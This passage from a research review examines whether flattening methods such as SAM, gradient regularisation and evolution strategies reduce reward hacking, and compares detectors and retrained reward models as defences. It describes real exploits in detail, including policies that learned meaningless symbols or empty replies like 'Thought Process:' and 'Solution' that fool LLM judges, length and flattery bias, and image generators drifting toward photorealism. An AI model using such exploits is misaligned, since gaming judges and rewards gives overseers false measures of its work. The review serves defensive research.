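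The next table gives results on eight test questions for the settings that reached an average reward above 0.85. The published rewards run from 0 to 1, where 0 means an error of 2,000 characters, so the table also lists the equivalent errors in characters.

| Method | Reward | Average length error | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 266 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
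| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 258 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 178 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 238 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 222 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| Evolution strategies, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 162 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

The first two rows leave out the runs that hacked the reward. This may be why GRPO without a penalty appears to have stayed closer to the original model than GRPO with one. It also means the table can't show how much reward the exploit earned.

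At a strength of 0.0167, the KL penalty prevented the exploit and gave almost the same reward as the best evolution strategies setting (0.911 against 0.919). But evolution strategies needed no penalty, changed the model less and gave more consistent results. Qiu and colleagues say that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much between runs, but they compare the most variable GRPO setting with the least variable evolution strategies setting. For the two settings with the highest rewards, the ratio is about 5.

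The test is also small. Each setting had four runs, and evolution strategies had three noise levels, so at most 12 runs could have shown the exploit. Seeing it in none of 12 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. The rewards aren't very good either, because the correct answers to the test questions have at most five characters and an average error of 162 means that the replies were still far too long on average. Qiu and colleagues use KL divergence as an indirect sign that the model can still answer questions. Since each test question has a known answer, the share of correct answers would have been a more direct held-out metric.

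They explain the result by saying that hacked solutions are narrow. But this exploit isn't narrow in the space of outputs, since replacing one meaningless symbol with another leaves the reward unchanged, and adding a symbol lowers it by only one point on a scale of 2,000. The exploit also scores no higher than the honest answer "8". Averaging could favour the honest answer only if weight noise made the hacking model's replies longer than the honest model's, or otherwise worse by the length measure, and nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

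Differences in sampling could explain the result even if flatness had no effect. GRPO picks each token at random according to its probability. With two prompts, 30 replies to each and 1,000 updates, it generates 60,000 replies, so a nonsensical symbol with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a reply would appear about six times even if training never made it more likely. Training can then reinforce it. Evolution strategies always use the most likely token, so the symbol would appear only if the weight noise made it the most likely one. Qiu and colleagues say that sampling token by token makes hacks easier to find. Their experiment changes both the sampling and the averaging, so it doesn't show which one mattered.

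In their paper summary on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference, Qiu and colleagues nevertheless list "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the general advantages of evolution strategies. Cognizant, whose AI lab developed the method, says the revised paper extends the work to harder reasoning tasks. But the additions are maths benchmarks and puzzles that measure how well the model solves problems, so the conciseness experiment is still the only evidence on hacking.

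Other work from 2026 examines different questions. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* compares evolution strategies with GRPO on accuracy and on the geometry of their solutions. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han ask why some projects need about 30 noisy copies of the model per update while others succeed with one. They trace most of the difference to the design and scaling of the reward. This doesn't contradict the smoothing account, because using fewer copies makes the estimate of the averaged reward noisier but doesn't change the average.

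As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated the conciseness result. Researchers could test the smoothing account directly, without further training, by adding the same random noise to the weights of two GRPO models, one that had learned the symbol exploit and one that gave honest short answers, and comparing how much reward each loses.

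## Experiments where flatness was tested for other benefits

Several groups have used SAM and related methods for purposes such as safer exploration or more varied answers. Their experiments give some idea of how flattening changes a policy and when it damages training, but they don't measure reward hacking.

### Changed conditions and noisy rewards

Lee and Yoon added SAM to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy-gradient algorithm that GRPO adapts, and trained agents on simulated control tasks. They varied the agents' actions, the physics of the simulation and the reward function, and report that flatter rewards helped in all three cases. According to the Asia Business Daily article *"Excelling Without Experience"... UNIST Develops New AI Reinforcement Learning Technique*, agents trained this way kept 80–90% of their average reward after changes in friction or weight, while agents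 trained by existing methods lost more than half. The article refers to real robots, but Lee and Yoon's abstract describes simulations.

Changes in friction and weight leave the reward correct, so tests that use them provide little evidence about over-optimisation. Tests with noise in the reward are more relevant, but random errors are much less dangerous than consistent ones. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The average error over 10,000 scores is typically about 0.01, so the best policy stays the same and the noise mostly makes training less steady. If a judge instead adds 1 point to every reply with extra brackets, the average error on those replies is still 1 point after 10,000 scores. A method could therefore cope well with random noise without reducing consistent errors like this one.

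### Rare accidents during learning

SHAPO takes its second gradient at a worse policy with similar behaviour. Mani and colleagues added it to existing algorithms for safe learning and tested each combination on four simulated tasks with five seeds. In two tasks, an agent had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In the other two, a four-legged or two-legged body had to run without falling. SHAPO improved safety, performance or both in every task.

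SHAPO also made the worst episodes less frequent. Mani and colleagues show this with the 95th percentile of the cost per episode for the four-legged body. They use the 80th percentile for the two-legged body because the 95th stayed near one, the cost of a fall, which means falls were still fairly common in that task.

SHAPO helped much less on a simulated cheetah task, where episodes continue however badly the cheetah moves. Mani and colleagues argue that SHAPO improves the lower tail of the results, and this task hardly has one. If they are right, SHAPO would probably do little against a policy that had already learned a reliable exploit, because its results would have no lower tail either.

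They also applied SAM only to the critic, the network that predicts future reward. This could make the agent less safe. They attribute this to the critic's squared-error loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. A reward model is also a predictor, so training it with SAM would not necessarily reduce its overestimates.

### Skills that survive later fine-tuning

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested FRPO, their method for preserving earlier training, by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths with either GRPO or FRPO and then fine-tuning it on 25,000 coding examples. FRPO gives more weight to low-scoring replies when λ is smaller. MATH500 is a set of 500 maths problems, and MBPP+ is a set of programming problems.

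| Training | MATH500 before coding | MATH500 after coding | MBPP+ after coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3 ± 2% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5 ± 3% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2% | 61.0 ± 3% | 61.2% |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5 ± 2% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, λ = 1 | 73.0% | 63.1 ± 2% | 62.0% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4% | 53.6 ± 2% | 61.8% |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4% | 59.3 ± 4% | 61.7% |
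| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6 ± 3% | 61.7% |

The GRPO model lost 30.7 points in maths, while the best FRPO model lost only 8.5, although both learned to code equally well. The ranges cover three repetitions of the coding stage, so they don't include variation between maths training runs. The dip at λ = 0.5 suggests that this variation is several points, which is too little to explain a gap of 22.

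The reward in this experiment came from checking maths answers, so what the policy learned from it was worth preserving. Sabbaghi and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests, using a less certain reward. On harmful prompts, this reward was the average score from two automatic judges, one of them StrongREJECT. After further fine-tuning on general instructions or grade-school maths, the FRPO models stayed safer than the GRPO models, as measured by StrongREJECT and by the refusal rate on another test, HarmBench. The refusal rate is better evidence because StrongREJECT was part of the training reward.

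A model can also score well on StrongREJECT because it has lost the ability to write useful replies, including harmful ones. One rival model's harmfulness score fell during the maths fine-tuning, and Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute this to a loss of general ability, since its helpfulness score had dropped to about 0.1. Small changes to a useless reply would probably leave it useless and its harmfulness score low, so this kind of error may well be flat.

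They also compared FRPO with ordinary SAM, added to GRPO with a radius of 0.05. After fine-tuning on grade-school maths, the SAM model kept more of its safety reward than the GRPO model but less than the FRPO model. The comparison slightly favours FRPO, because they tried many values of λ and reported only one SAM radius. Still, Mani and colleagues similarly found that SHAPO did better than a version that measured distance between weights instead of between behaviours.

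RSA-FT and GR both shift weights by a Euclidean distance. These results suggest that limiting the shift by its effect on behaviour instead might also work better against exploits, but neither comparison involved a faulty reward.

### More varied answers

Kim and colleagues used SAM to address another side effect of reward training. GRPO tends to concentrate a policy on a few solutions, so the policy gets more problems right on the first attempt but may solve fewer when given many attempts. Pass@K measures this as the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Kim and colleagues' method, Flat-RLVR, applies SAM at every tenth update and adjusts the radius during training. The next table compares GRPO with and without Flat-RLVR, showing averages and 95% confidence intervals over three seeds.

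| Model and task | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, with SAM | Pass@256, GRPO | Pass@256, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, maths | 15.6 ± 1.0 | 15.2 ± 0.6 | 64.8 ± 3.7 | 67.3 ± 3.0 |
| Llama 1B, maths | 6.5 ± 0.2 | 6.5 ± 0.1 | 48.4 ± 0.4 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |
| Qwen 3B, maths | 18.5 ± 0.2 | 18.2 ± 0.2 | 59.4 ± 0.7 | 61.4 ± 1.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, code | 56.7 ± 0.0 | 54.5 ± 0.1 | 85.6 ± 0.9 | 89.6 ± 1.6 |

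On maths, all the Pass@256 intervals overlap. For the 1.5B and 1B models, another table in the paper gives narrower intervals for the same runs, usually by a factor of about 2.5. With three seeds, a 95% interval extends 2.48 standard deviations either side of the mean, so the narrower figures are probably mislabelled standard deviations.

The averages also give small test sets a lot of weight because they count five sets equally, including three years of AIME, a US competition with 30 problems a year. For the 1.5B model, AIME 2026 accounts for about 60% of the total gain in Pass@256. The 7.8-point rise on that set amounts to two or three problems. On MATH500, Pass@256 fell from 72.7% to 72.5%.

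However, Pass@256 also rose with SAM by 1.2 to 3.4 points for two GRPO variants on both of the smaller models, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

On code, the intervals don't overlap, and SAM clearly lowered first-attempt accuracy while increasing variety. But the model before reward training scored 42.3% on Pass@1 and 91.5% on Pass@256, so the SAM model falls between it and the GRPO model on both measures. SAM may therefore have just weakened the training, and stopping GRPO early might give a similar result. That explanation is less likely on maths, because the SAM model solved 67.5% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, more than either the original 1.5B model (64.0%) or the GRPO model (63.1%).

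Applying SAM more often strengthened the trade-off. When Kim and colleagues used it every fifth update instead of every tenth, Pass@K rose further at large K, but Pass@1 fell noticeably.

Variety is not the same as honesty, though. Kim and colleagues count a reply as correct if the checker gives it full marks, so a reply that fools the checker also counts. Their theory concerns two such replies, a common one $o_h$ and a rarer one $o_l$, and the gap between their log-probabilities:

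$$D = \log\frac{\pi(o_h|q)}{\pi(o_l|q)},$$

where $q$ is the prompt. GRPO tends to widen the gap. They prove that SAM widens it less, provided that SAM's correction outweighs the error in their approximation. In their measurements, the gap did grow more slowly with SAM, and rare correct answers kept more of their probability.

Suppose that a policy solves a problem honestly 90% of the time and exploits the checker the other 10%, so the odds of an honest solution are 9 to 1. If GRPO multiplies those odds by 10, the exploit's share falls to 1.1%. If SAM halves the growth of $D$, the odds grow only by a factor of about 3.2 and the exploit's share falls to 3.4%. Flattening therefore leaves about three times as much exploitation. SAM protects any rare reply that scores well, whether or not it is honest, so it would protect the honest reply if the exploit were more common at the start.

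Pass@256 can also rise when a model's wrong reasoning becomes more varied. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time. Some of the gain on AIME could come from more varied guesses, and checking the reasoning behind the newly solved problems would show how much.

### Updates that push probability down

Training on preferences raises the probability of some replies and lowers that of others. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that SAM can affect these two kinds of update differently in DPO. DPO makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, but it has an unwanted side effect called squeezing. When training lowers the probability of the rejected reply, most of the lost probability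 goes to whatever output was already most likely, and even the preferred reply can become less likely.

Luo and colleagues study a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. This layer gives each possible token a raw score, or logit, which the model then converts to a probability. They follow the gap $e$ between the predicted probabilities and the training label, along one direction at a time:

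$$e_{t+1} \approx \big(1-\eta\mu\,[\lambda+\tilde\rho\lambda^2]\big)\,e_t.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ depends on the size of the layer's inputs, $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction and $\tilde\rho$ is a rescaled SAM radius. They represent a rejected reply by keeping the ordinary loss and making the learning rate negative, which turns learning into unlearning.

When $\lambda=0.4$, $\tilde\rho=0.5$ and $\eta\mu=0.1$, the gap shrinks by 4% per step without SAM and by 4.8% with it. When $\eta\mu=-0.1$, the gap grows at those same rates, so SAM speeds up squeezing as well as learning. A negative radius, $\tilde\rho=-0.5$, slows the growth to 3.2% per step.

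A three-token example makes the reason easier to see. Suppose a model gives A an 80% chance and B and C 10% each, and training pushes B down. The ordinary update changes each logit in proportion to the values in the first row below. In the other rows, the logits first shift by a distance of 0.5, and the update uses the gradient at that shifted point.

| Update | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
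|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.80 | −0.90 | +0.10 |
| Shift that makes B less likely (positive radius) | +0.87 | −0.95 | +0.08 |
| Shift that makes B more likely (negative radius) | +0.70 | −0.82 | +0.12 |

A gains the most in every row because each remaining token gains in proportion to its probability. SAM normally applies the shift that raises the loss. Here, the loss is high when B is unlikely, so the shift lowers B's probability and raises A's, and A then gains even more. A negative radius reverses the shift and reduces the squeezing.

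In code, however, the radius can be positive. Ordinary DPO code keeps the learning rate positive and puts the minus sign in the loss for the rejected reply. Raising that loss therefore makes the rejected reply more likely, which is the helpful shift in the last row. Luo and colleagues use a positive radius in their code for this reason, and show that the two conventions produce the same update.

The practical method shifts only the output layer to save time, and adds 2–3% to training time. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised DPO's win rate against human-preferred replies from 56.4% to 60.5% on a dialogue task and from 34.8% to 36.6% on summarisation. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions, from 19.0% to 23.1%. One measure of the larger model's overall curvature fell by only about 11%, so less squeezing may explain more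 of the gain than a flatter final solution does.

In a safety test, DPO lowered a small model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 72.3% to 70.8%, while DPO with the shift raised it to 75.4%. These percentages fit a test set of 65 prompts, which would mean 47, 46 and 49 refusals, a difference of at most three prompts. Adding the shift to an existing method that removes training pairs likely to cause squeezing produced a larger gain, raising the refusal rate from 78.5% to 87.7%, or about six prompts.

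GRPO also makes some replies less likely, because every reply that scores below its group's average has a negative advantage. Luo and colleagues did not test GRPO, but one can infer from their analysis that SAM with a positive radius should shift the weights in the helpful direction, making the penalised reply more likely before computing the gradient. This is because GRPO's usual code also has a positive learning rate and puts the minus sign in the loss.

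But GRPO's loss uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, while DPO's uses log-probabilities. The shift raises this ratio, which makes the whole gradient larger. In the three-token example, the changes would be +1.25 for A, −1.46 for B and +0.21 for C, so A gains more than it would without SAM. If the penalised token instead starts at 90% and the others at 8% and 2%, the push against it falls from 0.10 to about 0.06. With only two tokens and a small shift, SAM strengthens the push if the penalised token's probability is below one half and weakens it if the probability is above one half.

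This fits Mani and colleagues' calculation that SHAPO pushes harder against rare, harmful actions, since their objective uses the same ratio. Ackermann and colleagues' standard version of GR leaves the ratio out when it reuses replies, so it should behave more like DPO with the helpful shift.

The difference could matter for reward hacking. When exploits raise a group's average score, an honest reply can fall below that average and get a negative advantage. Lowering the honest reply's probability then mainly raises the probability of the most likely alternative, which may by then be the exploit. Some versions of SAM might speed up this shift and others slow it down. Researchers could test this by measuring how the probabilities of honest and exploiting replies change after a single update, with and without the ratio.

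### Image generators trained without a reward

*Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (Lee, Seo, Yoo and Yoon, ICCV 2025) reports two benefits of SAM for diffusion models in ordinary training, without a reward. One is robustness to errors that accumulate during sampling. The model learns from real pictures but generates new ones in steps, each working from its own earlier output, so a mistake at one step affects all the later ones. The other is robustness to quantisation, which saves memory by storing the weights with fewer digits and so changes each weight slightly.

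Neither benefit involves a proxy reward, so the study is not evidence about exploitation. It does suggest another possible reason people preferred Kim and Sim's RSA-FT pictures. Shifting the generator's weights during training may have made sampling more reliable, which could improve the pictures without removing any exploits.

### When flattening damages training

Flattening can also make training worse. In *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?*, a 2024 paper on image classifiers, Zhao, Zhang and Hu reported that gradient regularisation can lower accuracy when training uses an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, especially early in training, while the learning rate is still rising. Their remedy was to introduce the penalty gradually.

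Kim and colleagues needed similar precautions with SAM. They tested each of their adjustments separately on the 1.5B model, apparently with one run per setting:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.2 | 63.1 |
| GRPO with plain SAM | 9.8 | 64.6 |
| SAM with the gradients centred | 11.6 | 64.7 |
| SAM with a radius that shrinks during training | 13.8 | 65.5 |
| SAM with a smaller radius when few answers are correct | 15.5 | 65.8 |
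| SAM with all three adjustments | 15.0 | 67.5 |

Plain SAM reduced first-attempt accuracy by more than a third. The most effective single adjustment was to shrink the radius when few answers were correct. Since success rates are usually lowest at the start, this works somewhat like Zhao, Zhang and Hu's gradual introduction. But shrinking the radius later in training also helped, so the damage doesn't seem to be limited to the early updates.

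In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a 0.5B Qwen model on grade-school maths without letting the radius shrink, and the training reward collapsed to zero partway through. Ackermann and colleagues used GR with constant settings to train a model of the same size on the same set of problems, and its accuracy improved.

One possible reason is that SAM's shift, unlike GR's, keeps its full length even when the gradient is small and mostly noise. When the gradient norm is 0.1, SAM with Kim and colleagues' initial radius of 0.01 shifts the weights a hundred times as far as GR with Ackermann and colleagues' settings.

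Luo and colleagues' results were also sensitive to the radius. On the dialogue task, DPO alone beat the model from before preference training in 70.5% of comparisons. Adding output-layer shifts with radii of 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 gave win rates of 69.5%, 72.3%, 68.5% and 65.5%. Only 0.0001, the radius used in their main results, improved on DPO by this measure. Three of the four radii improved the win rate against human-preferred replies, so the method is less fragile than the first comparison suggests. At 0.01, both win rates were below those of DPO alone on both dialogue and summarisation.

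## Recorded exploits that small perturbations may not remove

Even with a well-chosen radius, flattening only helps if a small shift lowers an exploit's reward more than a good output's. Several studies describe real exploits in enough detail to judge whether that is likely. None of them tested flattening, so classifying their exploits as narrow or broad is mostly inference.

A ratio makes the question precise. Take an output $x_e$ that contains the exploit and a version $x_h$ of the same output that doesn't. If $r_\rho$ is the flattened reward at radius $\rho$, the share of the exploit's advantage that survives flattening is

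$$q(\rho) = \frac{r_\rho(x_e)-r_\rho(x_h)}{r(x_e)-r(x_h)}.$$

A value near 1 means the exploit keeps its advantage, and a value below zero means the honest version now scores higher. In the earlier example of bell-shaped peaks, at a radius of 0.1, $q$ is about −1.6 for the narrow false peak and about 1 for the broad one.

### Defects and style drift in images

The warped rackets and duplicated limbs that Hong and colleagues found may appear because the reward doesn't penalise them, rather than because they sit on reward peaks. On their 202 pairs of clean and defective images, eight existing reward models scored the clean image higher between 39% and 68% of the time, counting a tie as half. An object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and a model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt did so in 149. When the scores tie, the defective image has no reward advantage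 for flattening to remove. However, the images in each pair differ in more than the defect, so a defect could still affect the score of an otherwise identical image.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, audited 205 failures of FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, after reward training. They identified two recurring exploits but did not report how many failures each explains. In one, the generator added garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless lettering on a napkin. In the other, it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration.

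Both exploits, like other visible defects, are still present after a small pixel shift. The high-reward region for the style drift is almost certainly broad, because a reward that is higher for photographs should also be higher for every slightly shifted copy. The score for garbled lettering could depend more on fine detail in the strokes.

Of the rewards used in the image studies, the preference reward in these experiments is the closest to a flattened reward. Ban and colleagues trained it on about 5 million human votes from Arena, a website where people compare generators. They randomly changed each training image's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5%, and added pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. Over a 512 by 512 image, that noise has a length of about 4.4, but because it is random, it typically moves the image only about 0.005 along the reward's gradient.

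These alterations didn't make the reward safe to optimise. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, even the best checkpoint only matched the original generator according to one automatic judge (a 50.7% win rate) and lost to it according to another (41.7%). The pictures also followed their prompts less closely as training went on. They did not compare this reward with one trained on unaltered images, so the noise may still have prevented worse results.

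### Length and flattery

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that preference data often favour longer replies. A reward model can therefore learn to favour length for its own sake. Suppose it adds 0.01 points per word, so that a reply with 100 words of padding scores one point more than the same reply without the padding. If the worst small edit deletes five words, both replies lose 0.05 points and the padded one keeps its whole advantage, so $q$ is 1.

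Flattery probably works in much the same way. If a reward model gives higher scores to replies that praise the user's question, replacing "excellent" with "very good" should change the score little. A policy can also reach either bias gradually, through many replies that each score slightly higher than the last, and that route has no steep slope for flattening to discourage.

### Strings that fool a judge

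One would expect short strings that fool a judge to be much narrower. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found some when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with the 72-billion-parameter version as judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply was correct. By the end, 94% of the policy's replies were only "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all replies. The run had a KL penalty with a strength of only 0.01.

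Zhao and colleagues then tested several judges with ten empty replies, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in four languages. On grade-school maths problems, the 72B judge accepted each reply at least 77% of the time. The exploit is broad for this judge, since replacing "Thought process:" with a colon or a blank space barely changes the reward.

GPT-4o was harder to fool, and its results are more mixed. Zhao and colleagues used a sentence encoder to search about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to three of the original strings. For each string, they tested two of the five closest matches. This resembles the distance that Ackermann and colleagues suggest for text. GPT-4o accepted the strings at these rates on the same maths problems:

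| Original string | Accepted | Similar strings | Lowest rate as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 53.6% | "Let's do this step by step." 50.0%; "Let me solve it step by step." 42.8% | 0.80 |
| "Solution" | 40.1% | "Solution:" 36.6%; "The solution" 7.6% | 0.19 |
| "Thought process:" | 21.1% | "mental process" 16.1%; "Thought experiment" 4.8% | 0.23 |

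If the honest alternative is a wrong answer that always scores zero, the last column is a rough estimate of $q$. It is probably too high, because two neighbours are unlikely to include the worst one. Suppose a policy solves 30% of the problems honestly, and its correct answers keep their marks when reworded. Both "Solution" and the step-by-step sentence score higher than this policy on the raw reward. Taking the worst case among the tested neighbours would put "Solution" below the honest policy but leave the step-by-step sentence ahead, at 42.8%.

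Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own answer with the reference, largely ignoring the reply. This would explain why the large judge's errors are so broad, because a judge that ignores the reply gives every empty reply the same mark, which makes the reward flat. In support of this, when they removed the question from the judge's prompt, the 72B judge's average acceptance rate on these maths problems fell from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Changing the judge's prompt can therefore remove an exploit that persists when the reply is changed.

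Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts didn't reliably help. On the maths problems, the 72B judge's average acceptance rate rose to 95.5%, and a majority vote doesn't correct an error that the judge makes almost every time.

### Reward models under rewording

Small edits can also change the scores of outputs that are not exploits. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces, to pairs of replies in which one was known to be better. They usually changed both replies in the same way, so the better one should still have scored higher. In one case, swapping the formats of the two replies' final maths answers cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports large drops in accuracy for other reward models on the same benchmark, even under minor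 edits.

This roughness complicates the narrow-peak hypothesis. It shows that reward models do make the kind of errors that the theory of sharp pairs describes, but good replies can also lose their advantage after a harmless edit, so a flattened reward would penalise some of them along with the exploits.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a reply and its paraphrase similar scores. This is the nearest text equivalent of input flattening, although it changes the reward model instead of searching around each reply during policy training. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the standard and smoothed models ranked correctly:

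| Type of prompt | Original text, standard | Original text, smoothed | Changed text, standard | Changed text, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Smoothing reduced accuracy on the original text in every category and raised it on changed text in three of the four. On safety prompts, the gap between the two narrowed only because accuracy on the original text fell further. When Wu and colleagues used the smoothed model to choose a language model's outputs or to train it, the outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with those produced using the standard model. Despite this benefit, smoothing over paraphrases probably wouldn't remove length bias, because a paraphrase is usually about as long as the original.

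### Measurements that would settle each case

Researchers could estimate $q$ for most of these exploits without training another policy:

| Exploit | Likely width | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Warped or duplicated objects | Broad, or no gain at all | Repair the defect in the same picture and compare the two scores at several radii |
| Over-saturated colour | Broad | Reduce the saturation in steps and record how quickly the score falls |
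| Garbled text | Probably broad | Erase the lettering, then see how much of its advantage survives pixel shifts |
| Photographic drift | Broad | Shift matched photographs and illustrations of the same scene against the reward's gradient |
| Length and flattery | Broad | Add or remove one phrase at a time |
| Judge-fooling strings | Depends on the judge and string | Have the judge mark hundreds of close variants |

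These tests would measure the finished exploit. Flattening might still change which exploits a policy finds, and only training runs could show that.

### Penalties on uncertain samples

Other defences don't require exploits to be narrow. The studies of these defences don't compare them with SAM, GR or RSA-FT, but one study includes reference resets, which Ackermann and colleagues connect with flatness.

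That method is GARDO (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which applies the KL penalty only to the images with the least trustworthy scores, about 10% of each batch. It measures an image's uncertainty as the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward, minus the average share it beats on two other rewards, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. If an image beats 90% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the others, its uncertainty is 0.55.

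GARDO also resets the reference after at most 100 updates, or sooner if the KL divergence passes a small threshold. Unlike Ackermann and colleagues' resets, these can happen while the policy is still changing quickly, so they probably have less of a flattening effect. A third component gives more weight to good images that differ from the others in their group.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two narrow rewards, one for rendering text correctly and one (GenEval) for including the requested objects. HPSv3, a newer version of HPS, is a held-out metric here:

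| Training | Text score | HPSv3 after text training | GenEval score | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO learned nearly as well as training without a penalty and lost much less quality. But its HPSv3 score still fell below the original generator's on GenEval and, after longer training, on the text task (9.51). The GARDO paper also lists ImageReward and the aesthetic score as unseen metrics, but GARDO uses both to choose which images to penalise, so HPSv3 is a fairer check.

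This method suits exploits that other reward models can detect, such as the noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds produced by training on the text reward. It would be much less reliable against duplicated limbs. In Hong and colleagues' pairs, the aesthetic score was higher for the defective image 118 times out of 202, and the ImageReward score was higher for it 62 times.

### Detectors for known exploits

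A detector looks for the exploit directly, so the width of the reward peak doesn't matter. Ban and colleagues had a vision-language model check each picture for garbled text. To catch photographic drift, the model compared the picture with one that the original generator had made from the same prompt. A positive result cancels any above-average preference reward:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0),$$

where $z$ is the preference reward in standard deviations from the batch average, and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. A picture at +1.5 falls to 0 and one at −0.5 stays there. Clean pictures get no bonus, so the policy can't earn extra reward merely by pleasing the detector.

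With the Arena reward, the veto gave a 63.5% win rate against the original generator, while adding the detector's verdict to the reward as a bonus gave only 52.6%. But training without any detectors gave 64.2%, so the veto didn't improve overall quality. Better text rendering did account for more of the wins with the veto (9%) than without it (3%). Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without the veto gave the best result, 66.0%. Ban and colleagues don't report how often either exploit occurred before and after, which would be the most direct test, and they trained with only one random seed.

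Hong and colleagues got good results by adding a detector to the reward. The detector is a vision-language model that looks for unrealistic defects, and they refined its instructions using about 200 labelled images. Adding its score to the HPS reward raised an automatic judge's rating for realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the rating for aesthetics from 0.61 to 0.55, perhaps partly because the colours were less garish.

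Detectors suit broad exploits that developers have already noticed, but they don't protect against new ones. Even with a veto, a policy that learns to hide an exploit from the detector keeps its full reward.

### Retrained reward models

Retraining the reward model can lower the score of a whole class of outputs, including broad exploits. Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge in this way against strings that fooled it, before any policy training. They took 20,000 solutions written by a language model, kept only the opening sentence of each, and labelled these as wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty replies 12.6% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on 160,000 ordinary judgements reduced this to 1.1%, and adding the opening sentences to the training data reduced it to 0.1%. Agreement with human judgements stayed about the same. Most of the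 improvement came from the ordinary judgements, but the opening sentences cut the highest acceptance rate for any single string from 11.5% to 2.9%. These tests used fixed strings, and training a policy could turn up new ones.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, retrain the reward model while the generator is learning. They suspect reward hacking whenever generated images score higher on average than a set of good reference images, and they then train the reward model to score the references higher and the generated images lower. If the generator has adopted a garish style that the references lack, that style starts to lose reward.

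With PickScore as the reward, this method and ordinary GRPO training reached almost the same score (22.78 and 22.82), but people preferred the new method's image quality in 70% of comparisons. No such comparison at equal reward exists yet for RSA-FT. But some of PickScore's bias remained, and training on PickScore still tended to reduce image quality relative to the original generator.

The reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the policy may have improved by learning from these images as well as by avoiding exploits. But imitation alone doesn't seem to be enough. In a related experiment that replaced PickScore with a general-purpose vision model, people preferred the retrained-reward method to direct fine-tuning on the references in over 70% of comparisons for both quality and aesthetics. Retraining the reward is suited to exploits that change during training, if developers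 have reference images without the same faults.
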